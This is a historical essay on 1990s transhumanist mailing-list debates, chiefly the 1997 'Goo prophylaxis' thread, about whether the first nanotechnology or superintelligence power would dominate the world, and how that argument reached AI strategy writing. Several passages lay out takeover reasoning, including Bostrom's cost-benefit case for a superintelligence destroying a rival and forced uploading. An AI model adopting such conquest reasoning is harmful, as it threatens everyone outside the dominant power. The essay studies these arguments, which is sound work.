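# Arguments about AI dominance: 1990s transhumanist forums and today's strategy writing compared

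## Who argued about technological dominance online in the 1990s, and in what terms?

The argument about AI dominance is over whether the first group to build an AI far more capable than anyone else's could use it to control the rest of the world. The group might be a state, a company or a handful of programmers. Much of today's writing on AI strategy depends on the answer, but the argument took much of its present form in the 1990s, on electronic mailing lists where a few hundred transhumanists wrote to one another. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Those on the lists wrote about superintelligence, a mind (probably a machine) that far surpasses the best human minds, and molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves. Most of the early arguments about dominance were about nanotechnology.

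### The Extropians and their neighbours

Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California, and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988. They meant the name as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a critical portrait by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who knew some of the members, put the first print run at 50 copies and the later readership at several thousand subscribers. The 1993 issue listed as Neural Archive's *Extropy n.2* shows the kind of subjects the magazine covered, with the roboticist Hans Moravec on "Pigs in cyberspace", Hal Finney on electronic cash, and J. Storrs Hall on nanocomputers.

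An Extropy Institute, a series of conferences and, from 1991, the Extropians mailing list grew up around the magazine. The mailing list became the main place for argument. *The Subculture*, a history of the group, dates the institute's founding to 1990, while Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) dates it to 1992.

The list's politics were libertarian. In March 1997 More posted a leaflet to it, *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997), which raised the question of how free markets and voluntary associations could take over the useful functions of government, alongside topics such as life extension and machine intelligence. The leaflet also advertised material on abolishing income tax. According to Goertzel, the vast majority of members wanted to abolish government entirely or almost entirely. More later distanced himself from these politics and replaced the Extropian principle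 of "spontaneous order" with "open society". People with these libertarian views saw a single power ruling everything as close to the worst future imaginable, and many also believed that order comes from competition with nobody in charge. They were therefore likely to be good at finding reasons why no single winner would emerge, and perhaps too ready to believe them.

*The Subculture* describes a small community that grew from a few dozen to a couple of hundred people, and traffic on the Extropians mailing list varied widely. In *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*, Tim May (1996), a former subscriber, told the Cypherpunks, a list about cryptography and privacy, that the Extropians had posted more each day than the Cypherpunks for most of 1993. By his account, complaints about noise then led to ratings for posters and attempts at quotas, and he and others left. Wilson (1994), in *Extropians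 List Statistics*, forwarded a count for late May and early June 1994 that shows 24 messages from 21 people. By early 1996, Tim May was hearing of whole days without a message. The list revived after it moved to a new server that July, and a monthly index, *Extropians By Subject*, shows 1,633 messages for August 2000. Kane, in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, counted about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 a day.

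Two other forums contributed to the same arguments. Hall, the writer on nanocomputers, founded and moderated sci.nanotech, a discussion group on Usenet, the worldwide system of public message boards that predates the web. He was also among *Extropy*'s most frequent authors, with six articles by the count in Reboil's *Extropy*. The other forum, the Foresight Institute, was more respectable. Eric Drexler, the engineer who made nanotechnology famous, founded it in 1986 with Christine Peterson, then his wife, to prepare the world for the technology. MIT Technology Review reported that one of the institute's conferences in the late 1990s had about 300 registered attendees, more than 120 of them from academic or government laboratories, and a Nobel laureate as keynote speaker. The magazine also described Drexler as visibly angry at the podium.

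### The people who recur

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise the idea of a technological singularity. Thirteen did, and an open debate followed on the Extropians mailing list from 6 to 20 September. The invitation list in Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* includes all the main figures in the dominance argument, as well as less expected names such as the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long.

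Hanson went on to George Mason University. More was president of the Extropy Institute and later spent a decade running Alcor, a company that preserves the dead at low temperature in the hope of reviving them. Finney was a programmer and cryptographer who received the first Bitcoin payment in 2009. In *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, Tabarrok (2023) names him as one of three Extropians likely to have been Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor. Carl Feynman, a computer engineer, is the son of the physicist Richard Feynman, whose 1959 lecture first raised the possibility of building with atoms. Anders Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden with a reputation for knowing everything.

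Nick Bostrom was a young philosopher at the London School of Economics when he and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998, partly to give the movement a home outside libertarian politics. By 2005 he was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the places where academic work on AI strategy began. Two other participants in the old debates also worked there. Sandberg stayed for many years, and Drexler became a senior research fellow and turned to the risks of AI, according to the EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*.

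Eliezer Yudkowsky was the youngest, a self-taught teenager who wanted to reach superintelligence as soon as possible. He proposed what he called a seed AI, a program of moderate ability built to rewrite and improve itself. In March 1999 he started a restricted list for people who would work on it. Its founding notice, *LIST: Singularitarians*, allowed only practical posts and ruled out futuristic debate. The Singularity Institute grew out of that list. Yudkowsky has since reversed his position, and in 2025 he published a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. When he, More and Sandberg met again online in January 2026, he proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would stand ready to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026).

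### Two starting texts

The first book that people on the lists were expected to have read was Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). Its central device is the assembler, a molecular machine able to "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist" (wording preserved in the Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*). The strategic worry arose because an assembler could build another assembler. Drexler imagined a machine that copies itself in a thousand seconds. After ten hours, the number of machines would have doubled 36 times, to more than 68 billion. He said that raw materials and energy would run short at some point, but until then a rival who started ten hours later would have one machine against 68 billion.

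Drexler called whoever builds the assembler first the leading force. He assumed somebody would build it, since banning the research in one country would leave it to others, so he asked who the leading force would be and what it would do with its head start. He hoped it would be democracies working together, and he wanted them to build active shields, automatic defences that would find and disable dangerous self-copying machines much as white blood cells attack germs. The shields have to be in place before the danger is, so the plan works only if the leading force is far enough ahead to finish them. Drexler meant them as pure defence, but a shield able to stop any hostile machine anywhere could presumably stop a rival's machines as well, and a rival government might have trouble distinguishing it from an offensive weapon.

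His later writing with colleagues made the race explicit. In a scenario from the Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of their 1991 book, Japan leads, Europe is behind and resentful, and the United States is catching up because of its software. Military strategists on all sides play out nanotechnology wars in their heads and on computers, and "come away shaken". Mark Gubrud concluded, in a conference paper in the Foresight Institute archive, that a world with assemblers would eventually need an integrated international security system. He thought that relying on each country's own strength put the world on course for its next world war.

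Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, wrote the other text for a NASA symposium in March 1993. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) defines the singularity as the point at which technology produces something more intelligent than humans, after which the old ways of predicting the future stop working. He listed four routes to it: intelligent computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

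Vinge argued from the speed at which minds solve problems. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can run "what if" questions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds faster and better than ours would open a similar gap, and they would also design their successors. He expected the change to outpace any earlier technical revolution and asked what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards. He thought nobody could stop it, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. He explained why people would race but not who would win, and his essay never says that the first to arrive will rule.

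People feared nanotechnology more than AI as a weapon, partly because an assembler would do what its owner told it, so the right question was who would get it first. By contrast, Vinge insisted that a superhuman machine would be nobody's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. If he was right, the group that built it might not be the power that ruled afterwards. Nanotechnology also had more detailed engineering behind it. Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) worked through the physics at textbook length, whereas participants at an August 1992 workshop on thinking machines, Vinge reports, could not agree on how much computing power a brain has. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it, while another conjecture put them short by a factor of ten billion. People also feared how destructive nanotechnology could be. Drexler pointed out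 that a self-copying machine made of common elements would not need the rare isotopes or large factories that a nuclear arsenal requires.

Many chemists rejected these claims, and the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that such assemblers were impossible. They remain hypothetical. Arguments about AI kept the same form, in which a technology multiplies itself and its first owner has it alone for a while.

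### Leads, and what spreads

The participants often went from "first" to "in charge" in a single sentence, skipping several separate claims. Lead time is the number of months or years the follower needs to reach what the leader has now. First-mover advantage is the benefit a group gets from reaching a technology before its rivals, whether or not the benefit lasts. A firm can be first with a product and still lose the market. A decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term from 2014, is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world, though a state with such a lead might choose not to. If nobody gets or uses such a lead, the result is a multipolar world, with several independent powers, none able to control the rest.

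How much a lead matters depends on how fast AI improves. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual tasks could design an even better machine, since designing machines is itself an intellectual task. An intelligence explosion is the resulting feedback loop, in which AI improves AI and each round speeds up the next. Yudkowsky's seed AI was a plan for starting one. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in days or months, while a slow takeoff takes years or decades. A rival six months behind has a somewhat worse product in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one the leader could complete the whole transition in those six months.

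Writers in both eras have used the word "diffusion" to mean both catch-up and adoption. Catch-up is the spread of know-how from the leader to its rivals through published papers, hired engineers and stolen designs. It now also happens through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and through distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs and gains some of its abilities. Adoption is the spread of a technology into use by firms, governments and the public. Catch-up determines how long a lead lasts, and adoption determines how much the leader can do with it in the meantime. They can happen at different speeds. For example, rivals might copy a medical program in weeks even though hospitals take ten years to adopt it.

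The claim that "technology diffuses slowly" can support either side. If rivals are slow to learn, the leader stays ahead, but if society is slow to use the invention, the leader gains little from its lead and rivals have time to catch up. Vinge's essay hints at both slow adoption and catch-up by rivals. He wrote that without superhuman minds, progress would bring a glut of technical riches "never properly absorbed", and elsewhere he described the modern world as one "where losers take on the winners' tricks".

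### What Bostrom meant by a singleton

Bostrom called the end state a "singleton", and by the time of Hanson's debate he already had a long, unfinished paper about it online. On 8 September 1998, in *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, Bostrom (1998) replied to Yudkowsky, who had described Bostrom's view as predicting a "noncompetitive ecology". Bostrom repeated his earlier definition of a singleton as "a power which does not face any external competition", one whose behaviour is "constrained only by physical nature and by self-imposed standards". He objected to Yudkowsky's wording because a singleton could choose to allow ferocious competition inside itself. The post also states a singleton thesis, that a permanent singleton will form in the non-distant future.

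Seven years later, Bostrom (2005) expanded the definition in *What is a Singleton?*. The paper describes a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent internal and external threats to its own supremacy and has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine would qualify. The definition even covers a moral code that everyone comes to follow and enforce, or a convergence of all advanced cultures on the same values. An ordinary world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

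The forecast became weaker as the definition of a singleton widened. Bostrom's 2005 hypothesis is only that intelligent life from Earth will "(eventually)" form a singleton, which he thought more likely true than not. He dropped "permanent" from the thesis, though he still allowed that a singleton might prove perpetually stable. The wider definition and looser deadline make the forecast easier to fulfil. It could come true through centuries of treaties, without any laboratory taking over, so someone can accept it and still doubt that the first AI company will rule the world. The same note presents the narrower claim about first builders as one route among several: an agency with a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology could use it to stop others from catching up. Whether a singleton would be good is a separate question, but the Extropians, given their politics, rarely separated it from whether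 one would form.

### What the archive can bear

The main evidence for all this is the list archive. It can show that an argument existed by a certain date, how it was worded, and who replied. Influence is harder to establish, because two people can reach the same idea separately, and a later author may have found it at a conference or in a novel.

The record is also incomplete. The public archive begins in 1996, when More (1996) told subscribers in *The Extropian Principles* that posts were now appearing on it. Subscribers had agreed to keep earlier discussions private, so the archive is missing the noisy year of 1993, along with anything they said about Vinge's essay when it was new. There is also a gap of about a year and a half between the old archive and its successor. Some dates are unreliable, and the index for August 2000 includes messages dated 1996 and 2036. Most of the web links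 in the posts are dead, which matters when a post linked to its argument instead of stating it.

People wrote these messages quickly, often late at night and often to win an argument. Bostrom, who was fond of the lists, says that the quality of the postings varied, "putting it mildly", though he thought the best were well ahead of anything in print. The writers were also self-selected. Few had any experience of diplomacy or military planning, and almost nobody spoke for a government. The absence of an objection from the archive is only weak evidence that nobody had thought of it.

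An objection from the 1990s may since have been answered, dropped or borne out. It has been answered if a later argument or finding addresses it directly and shows where it fails. It has been dropped if writers stopped discussing it without anyone having answered it. It has been borne out if events went the way it predicted. For claims about AI, the evidence for that comes mostly from 2025 and 2026. An objection can be both dropped and borne out, since it can still be right after people stop repeating it.

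## Why did some think the first to build it would rule, and what did critics reply in 1997?

In August 1997 Bostrom asked the Extropians mailing list how best to deal with the spread of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. He thought that even early nanotechnology might be able to kill all intelligent life on Earth, perhaps before anyone had settled much of space. He offered a world government as one possible answer and asked whether anyone had a better one. The discussion soon got the title "Goo prophylaxis", after the list's word for tiny machines that copy themselves and destroy whatever they reach. It ran into early September, and much of it was about whether the first group to have the technology would rule everyone else.

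### The claim, and the objection from history

Finney expected a stalemate in which cooperating replicators (machines that copy themselves) would hold fairly stable regions, with "war zones" between them and borders that shifted as either side gained a local advantage. On 26 August Bostrom answered that his intuitions were "exactly the opposite". Finney seemed to assume that the first nanopower, the first group with advanced nanotechnology, would fail to win dominion over the world. Bostrom found that "very dubious" but did not yet argue why. He also doubted that a stalemate would be stable if it did come about, though he admitted that he had no short explanation.

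Mark Grant, another subscriber, replied the same day with a parody. He imagined someone on the Extropians list of 1937 thinking that the first nuclear power would probably win the world, and someone on the list of 1337 writing the same about gunpowder. He wrote that new weapons had often frightened people in this way, but that a balance of power soon returned as long as several groups could develop the technology. He conceded only that a single group might now be powerful enough to stop everyone else's research. Bostrom took up this possibility as one of his main reasons for thinking the first nanopower would rule. He also thought a stronger nanopower could eliminate a weaker one and then easily repair its own war damage. He insisted that he was only predicting, and that people should not let their wishes influence their estimates.

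Yudkowsky attacked the analogy. He wrote that nanotechnology could subdue an enemy "within days", which gunpowder could never do, and that nuclear weapons could have done it, "but we didn't". In *Goo prophylaxis*, Forste (1997) replied that a technology that does not exist cannot subdue anyone, and recommended the conditional mood. His objection was also substantive. Grant's precedents are real, but they come from technologies that took years or centuries to build up, and Yudkowsky set them aside by assuming a speed he had not argued for. To advance the argument, someone had to describe how nanotechnology would arrive.

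### Feynman's ladder

In *Goo prophylaxis*, dated 27 August, Feynman (1997) rejected the standard story, in which somebody goes very quickly from present technology to machines built of diamondoid, the stiff, diamond-like material of Drexler's designs. He accepted that an army fighting such machines would be like a bear fighting a helicopter gunship. But he wrote that there were nanopowers already, because life is a nanotechnology. It is abundant and energy-efficient, but also sloppy, slow to reproduce and physically weak. Diamondoid machinery would be precise, fast and tough, and he doubted that engineers would leap from one end of that range to the other.

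His reason was that a stiffer assembler can be more precise and can put together more tightly bonded materials, which are themselves stiffer. It therefore takes a stiff assembler to make a stiffer one, so engineers have to work up through the materials in order.

| Rung | What Feynman meant by it |
|---|---|
| Nylonoid | Protein, the material of living things, about as strong and stiff as nylon |
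| Kevlaroid | Unbranched polymer chains with one degree of freedom where proteins have two |
| Quartzoid | Strongly cross-linked ceramics, assembled in solution |
| Sapphireoid | Similar ceramics, mostly aluminium oxide, assembled in a vacuum |
| Diamondoid | The material of Drexler's machines |

One critic argued that each step towards diamondoid weapons would be valuable in its own right and would take thousands of "genius-years", meaning years of work by good scientists and engineers. Nobody would therefore complete every step "alone and in secret". By the time anyone had diamondoid weapons, the world would have had years of practice fighting with kevlaroid, quartzoid and sapphireoid ones.

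The argument depends almost entirely on how much work each step of development takes. If a small team could complete a step in a summer, it might finish the last one before anybody noticed. Bostrom asked why he should believe the work would take thousands of genius-years, when Drexler already had some nice designs and the main thing missing seemed to be the tools to build them.

Feynman replied that he expected a complete assembler in about a millennium at the rate Drexler and his fellow researcher Ralph Merkle were going. After years of work, they had produced some bearings, a transmission and a couple of other parts. The smallest self-reproducing organism Feynman could point to, the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, seemed to need about a million bits of information. He put a car or a medium-sized program at about the same, and it had taken at least thousands of genius-years to get from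 no experience of cars to a reasonably effective one. The operating system OS/360 had taken 5,000 man-years in the 1960s, not counting the earlier research that made it possible. He did not expect simulation to save much of this work, because "reality always holds surprises". In his own current software project, 26% of the code existed to test the rest, and he still expected bugs.

Bostrom answered that cars and commercial software have to work fairly well, whereas a first replicator only has to work at all. He cited Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, where he believed people had built a general-purpose computer by combining identical parts into larger identical parts. He wrote that this was hard but nowhere near a task for thousands of genius-years. Curt Adams, another subscriber, objected that nobody had built a self-copying pattern in Life and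 that Conway had only proved that one was possible. Feynman thought the analogy was bad because Life is a perfect world in which engineering reduces to mathematics, and a single wrong pixel would destroy any of the Life machines he had seen. He also saw no use for a crude replicator. If a machine on average breaks down before it has copied itself, its numbers cannot grow, so it is as useless as a rocket that reaches only 90% of orbital speed.

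Bostrom conceded to Adams that software might be the right comparison and that, if so, it would support Feynman. On the state of Drexler's designs, he wrote "I stand corrected". He then made a smaller claim, that even a replicator that could survive only inside a sealed tank could produce unlimited military equipment "practically for free". Feynman, who had already judged such machines far less potent, and Forste, who expected crude designs to be easy to counter, disagreed. Assemblers remain hypothetical nearly thirty years later, and Feynman's sense of the difficulty has held up better than Bostrom's. But a technology that is very hard to build can still give its first owner a dangerous lead.

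### Could the leader keep its lead?

Bostrom had asked whether the first group to reach each step wouldn't use its great benefits to pull further ahead. Feynman thought that the leader would reveal its advantage. It would need massive resources to develop the next generation, and it could raise them only by selling products or threatening people, both "highly visible activities". Once the world saw how much power was available, everyone would work furiously to catch up, and the leader would have competitors, as Ford does in making cars.

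Bostrom replied that a leader could sell goods without explaining how it made them, or use early nanotechnology to build better computers for its military while keeping the project secret. He added that the leader would be working hard too, and if everyone works equally hard, whoever starts ahead should finish first.

The argument that the leader would stay ahead assumes that its followers work separately. Damien Sullivan, who posted as "The Low Golden Willow", pointed out that they could pool their efforts and bring more brainpower than the leader had. Sullivan thought this would erase the lead but not reverse it, because the easiest way to collaborate would be through ordinary public science, which the leader could presumably read too. Bostrom answered that the leader could also collaborate and would be the more attractive partner. "So much the better for spreading the knowledge," wrote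 Feynman. A leader that recruits partners keeps its lead partly by sharing it, and the resulting power is a coalition. Bostrom could accept this outcome because, as he later explained, he distinguished powers by their goals, so one nanopower might include many nations with similar aims.

Feynman's best argument about catch-up was that followers can avoid the pioneer's mistakes. In 1940, he wrote, every government in the war had to guess which new weapons would prove useful. Germany wasted huge resources on rocket planes and ballistic missiles, while Britain and the United States chose radar, codebreaking computers and the atomic bomb. After the Americans used the bomb, the Soviet Union knew where to put its effort and caught up quickly, even with a devastated economy. A leader in nanotechnology would likewise give its rivals clues whenever it exploited an advance. They could go straight to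 what worked while the leader spent time on new approaches that failed. Feynman called this absolutely standard in competition between companies, where the second to make a new product often dominates the market.

The Soviet example is more complicated than he suggested. As Grant mentioned later in the thread, Manhattan Project scientists had passed information to the Russians because they feared a world with only one nuclear power, so the Soviets knew more than just that a bomb was possible. This hardly affects the question of whether a leader can keep its lead, because leaks shorten leads too, and Grant took them as a sign that attempts to control information about nanotechnology would fail. Forste expected open science to stay at least level with any secret work, unless governments put large amounts of tax money into secret projects, as the US National Security Agency did with cryptography.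 He saw this as one more reason to shrink the public sector, a typical Extropian position.

Bostrom accepted that followers have an advantage over the leader as it was at the same stage, but argued that they are still behind the leader as it is now. They also learn what works without learning how to do it, a distinction he took from Drexler. For example, a leader could mass-produce medicines that others can make only at great cost, and the pills would reveal little about the process. Both sides could be right, since a follower can gain on the leader every month and still be too late, depending on what the leader can do in the meantime.

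### Condition F1

Bostrom accepted Feynman's ladder but thought that a single step on it might be decisive. On 28 August he suggested that some neighbouring generations of the technology could differ so much in military value that whoever had the later one would have "an easy match" against whoever had the earlier one. Even if development was long and slow overall, he thought, slight progress would at some point bring a huge military advantage. In the same message he agreed with Feynman that nuclear weapons would seem to keep some deterrent value in the early stages. Sullivan then objected that the other powers could still use them against whoever was ahead.

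On 31 August Bostrom tried to write down exactly what his critics had to show. He pictured progress as a sequence of discoveries and compared how far along it the leader and its competition have got. In shorter symbols than his, call those two positions L and C. He then marked certain points on the sequence:

- A(i) is the point at which someone can make universally destructive goo of generation i.
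- D(i) is the point at which someone can build a global immune system, a defence against goo of generation i or lower.
- W is the point at which someone has a good defence against atomic, biological, chemical and conventional weapons.

His condition F1 is that, for every i:

(L ≥ A(i) and L ≥ W) → (C ≥ D(i), or for some j, C ≥ A(j) and L < D(j))

The archived formula is missing the arrow ("implies") between its two halves, and the brackets around the second half are a reconstruction, but no other reading makes good sense. The formula means that whenever the leader can attack with some generation of goo and is safe from older weapons, its rivals can either stop that goo or retaliate with goo that the leader cannot stop.

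The clause about older weapons answers Sullivan's objection, because F1 requires nothing of the rivals while they can still deter the leader with nuclear weapons. The words "for every i" make the critics' position harder to defend, because the balance must hold at every generation. Bostrom needs it to fail only once, for long enough that the leader notices and can act.

The lead needed to break the balance depends on how far defence lags behind attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader can make goo up to generation 5 and its rival only up to generation 3, and that the rival cannot stop generation 5. If the leader can stop goo only up to generation 2, the rival can still retaliate and F1 holds. If the leader can stop goo up to generation 4, it can strike without fear of reprisal, even though its lead is still two generations. Drexler meant his active shields as pure defence,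 but they would move a leader from the first case towards the second.

Bostrom argued that even if F1 were true, the result might not be a stable multipolar world. He borrowed Drexler's example of two men pointing guns at each other's heads. Their power is balanced, but the situation is unstable because each has a reason to shoot first. The critics would therefore need a further argument, F2, for why a first strike would not be a good idea. The archived sentence describing F2 breaks off before the end, so the exact claim is lost. A few days earlier, Bostrom had agreed with Yudkowsky that if a first strike is likely enough to succeed, mutual deterrence fails and a single group should hold the technology. He added that the group could be democratic.

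### The same lead, measured in generations

Bostrom had two reasons to think F1 false. One was that people can design machines before anyone can build them. If engineers have already designed many such machines, the leader can build a lot of them as soon as the tools arrive, so a stage that seemed to need years of work may already be mostly finished.

His other argument concerned the design cycle, the time it takes to get from one generation of technology to the next. He said design cycles get shorter as technology advances, so the same difference in calendar time means a larger technological gap. He expected this to happen when people begin to develop machine intelligence, if not sooner.

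Suppose a follower is always 12 months behind. If each generation takes 24 months, the follower is half a generation behind, and the two sides have the same generation half of the time. If each generation takes three months, the follower is four generations behind. The gap in generations grows because both sides have sped up equally while the lead has stayed at 12 months.

If the follower has Feynman's advantage and can skip the blind alleys, so that it needs only half as long for each generation, it draws level after 12 months in both cases, because it covers in one year the ground that took the leader two. With slow generations it is never more than half a generation behind during that year, but with fast ones it starts the year four generations behind. If any of the steps between them is the dangerous one, the leader has months to use it. So Feynman could be right that followers catch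 up, and Bostrom could still be right about the danger.

### If superintelligence comes first

Bostrom had also asked what would happen if superintelligence came before nanotechnology, or early in its development. He argued that a superintelligence could do a thousand genius-years of work in a short time, so the bottleneck would almost certainly be the molecular tools. Once those existed, nanotechnology would mature almost instantly. Feynman replied, "I entirely agree."

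This was a large concession. Suppose a rung takes 5,000 years of skilled work. A thousand engineers would need five years to finish it, but a machine that could do the work of a million engineers would need less than two days. That would eliminate the years of practice with intermediate weapons that were supposed to protect everyone. Feynman also argued that the leader would give itself away because it would have to sell or make threats to pay for thousands of engineers. Much of that argument fails too, since an owner of superintelligence might not need the money. Feynman's case against a dominant first nanopower therefore holds only if nanotechnology matures before superintelligence arrives.

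Feynman conceded more than he had to, though. In the same message he had argued that simulation is not enough, and that engineers have to put a machine out in the world, watch it break and redesign it. A superintelligence would presumably need fewer trials than people do, but it would still have to build a kevlaroid assembler before a quartzoid one, and each experiment would take as long as the chemistry takes. "Almost instantaneous" follows only if thinking can replace nearly all of the testing. Bostrom did not argue that it can, and Feynman did not press him on it.

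The concession also leaves open how superintelligence itself would arrive. If it came in expensive steps, each useful and visible, Feynman could apply the same argument to successive AI systems, and today's evidence on how quickly rival developers catch up would bear on it directly. If it came from a small program that improved itself, as Yudkowsky hoped, there might be no intermediate steps for anyone to see. Bostrom asked Feynman how likely superintelligence was to come first, but Feynman's point-by-point reply broke off with "More later. Must sleep." before it reached the question.

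### Would conquest pay?

Feynman argued that a leader able to conquer its rivals might still see no profit in it. He thought the existing world was stable because subduing a smaller power usually costs more than its submission is worth. Nanotechnology would make conquest cheaper, but it would also make the spoils less valuable, because everything else would get cheaper. People could get raw materials from the asteroid belt and room by building space colonies. He could not see what was left to gain from exterminating foreigners, especially when they would have at least nuclear weapons, and perhaps nanotechnology only one generation behind.

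"Forget about the earth," Bostrom answered, because half the universe was at stake. On 31 August he set out his reasoning as a cost-benefit analysis for a superintelligence deciding whether to destroy a younger rival that refuses to merge with it. The superintelligence would use some resources for a short time, perhaps have some damage to repair, and lose whatever the rival would have produced and traded. It would gain the rival's half of all the resources that anyone will ever colonise, and safety from attack until it meets an alien civilisation. Bostrom did not think the lost trade mattered much, because the winner could use the captured resources to produce the same goods without paying for them. He thought only mutual annihilation or strong ethical motives could plausibly change the result.

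On 3 September, in *Goo prophylaxis*, Bostrom (1997) posted four points on which he thought the mailing list was near consensus. The fourth was that, ethical motives aside, a nanotechnology power able to eliminate its competition would gain more than it lost by doing so. Feynman replied, "I utterly disagree," and Forste called the point "flat-out false". Sandberg disputed two of the other points and remarked that the consensus seemed to lean towards Bostrom's own views.

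Forste's reason was comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Finney thought the principle did not apply, and his logic was right, because the principle shows only that trade is better than no trade, not that it is better than taking everything the other party has. Slavery is usually less productive than trade because slaves have little reason to work hard, but Finney supposed nanotechnology could make a conqueror's control complete. Forste replied that conquerors lose the use of the minds they conquer, which are worth more than land in a modern economy, and that nobody yet knew how to control a mind or build one from scratch. His objection is good against human conquerors but much weaker against the superintelligence in Bostrom's analysis, which could perhaps supply its own minds.

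Peter McCluskey challenged the proviso that the attacker must be able to succeed. He argued that no attacker can be sure of success in advance, because its enemy may have hidden defences or invent new ones. A failed strike would leave powerful opponents with more reason to destroy the attacker. He concluded that only an omniscient power should feel confident about striking first.

McCluskey set the threshold too high if one accepts Bostrom's accounting. Let p be the chance that the strike succeeds, and assume that a failed strike loses everything. Striking is then worth p times the whole universe, and a peace certain to last is worth half of it, so striking is the better choice whenever p is above one half. Any risk that the rival will attack later lowers the threshold further. But this result depends on Bostrom's assumption that twice the resources are worth twice as much. A leader who thinks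 half the universe is 99% as good as all of it, and who trusts the peace, needs p above 0.99. Feynman's sarcasm about the asteroid belt amounted to the same point, that someone who already has more than enough gains little by taking the rest. He and Bostrom disagreed less about the drawbacks of conquest than about whether a leader would ever have enough.

The number of rivals may also matter. Adams accepted the fourth point for two powers and rejected it for several, without giving a reason. One possible reason is that destroying one rival shows the others what to expect. Sullivan doubted that a nanotechnology laboratory that took over the world could do anything with it. The staff would know how to build molecular machines, but not how to cure Alzheimer's disease or modify an aeroplane. If they waited to act until they had AI or a detailed understanding of the brain, other laboratories would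 have nanotechnology too. This lack of knowledge would be a much bigger problem for a small group than for a large state, and hardly a problem for a superintelligence.

### Would anyone do it?

Finney accepted the fourth point but still doubted that the first nanopower would act on it. He had written on 2 September that most people would refrain from destroying the world if they had the power to. If everyone had that power, someone would use it, but at first only one or a few groups would have nanotechnology. He thought an argument from game theory would not persuade most people to kill innocents "whose only crime is to be potential future competitors". He expected the laboratories to start on defences such as Drexler's active shields, even though that would probably mean making destructive goo themselves.

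Finney was nearly as sceptical of benevolent takeovers. Bostrom had described a future in which everybody lives as software in a virtual world whose laws of physics prevent mass murder. When another subscriber asked whether people who refused would have to go in anyway, Bostrom answered "Yes." Finney thought few people had the confidence and arrogance to carry out such a plan.

Bostrom replied that his fourth point was about what would be rational without ethics. He said he had not claimed that the first power would act that way, although he thought it rather likely. Sullivan was unwilling to separate rationality from ethics. He suggested that if nearly every ethical system condemns an act, "our evolved morality may know more than you do".

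On 4 September Finney developed that idea with the example of the United States after the Second World War, when it alone had the atomic bomb. It accepted decades of cold war by leaving the Soviet Union alone, but he thought the world was very likely better off than it would have been under fifty years of an American nuclear empire. One practical objection to conquest is that resentful survivors eventually strike back, but he granted that this would not apply to nanotechnology, which might leave no survivors. His remaining objection was that a conqueror that had destroyed everyone else would find the next atrocity easier and might turn on its own parts when it ran out of enemies. Finney admitted that this was "a pretty fuzzy argument".

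Bostrom noted that John von Neumann and Bertrand Russell had both favoured a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. He was not sure what would have been best, but no attack took place, and he acknowledged that one might not take place the next time either. Grant thought morality had little to do with American restraint. He wrote that the bombs of the time could have devastated parts of the big cities, but the Americans would still have needed an infantry invasion to win. If he was right, American restraint during the nuclear monopoly is weak evidence that people with the power to dominate the world will decline to use it, because the United States never had that power.

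Finney's case is also mostly about killing, whereas Bostrom was by this time describing something milder. Anyone willing to cooperate could join the dominant power, and he hoped this would include most of the world, "perhaps excluding some rogue states and possibly China". The rest would have to cooperate or give up their military power, and the coalition would do whatever it took to keep dangerous nanotechnology out of their hands. He had already suggested that voters might more readily accept subjugating an enemy without bloodshed, which advanced nanotechnology would make possible. Conscience would stop most people from exterminating a rival nation, but many governments would be much less reluctant to disarm one.

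Before the thread ended, another subscriber asked if someone would summarise it. Bostrom answered that he was planning a paper on nanotechnology and strategy that would draw on the discussion.

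## How did the argument reach today's AI strategy papers?

Bostrom himself took the argument from the mailing lists into print. On 12 May 2001, in a post to the Extropians list titled *Existential Risks*, he announced a presentable version of a paper he had given at the latest Foresight Institute gathering (Bostrom, 2001). People in two of the old forums could therefore read or hear the paper before any journal published it. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published it the next year as *Existential Risks*, which presents both nanotechnology and machine intelligence as technologies that might decide whether humanity has a future (Bostrom, 2002).

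### How AI took nanotechnology's place

Bostrom's *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997) had already explained why whoever had either superintelligence or molecular machines would soon have the other. A superintelligence could tell engineers how to build molecular machines, and those machines could build copies of the best human brains that ran at least thousands of times faster. An argument about dominance could therefore start from either technology.

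Bostrom kept the pairing of superintelligence and nanotechnology in his 2005 singleton paper, where he worried that either could give a state, an elite group or an individual "a decisive technological advantage". He described the paper as a write-up of informal remarks from 2002. Almost all of its few references are to the old circle: Drexler on the decisive lead, Gubrud on nanotechnology arms races, Hanson on a race to colonise space, and Bostrom himself. The one outsider is the journalist Robert Wright, cited for the long trend towards larger political units.

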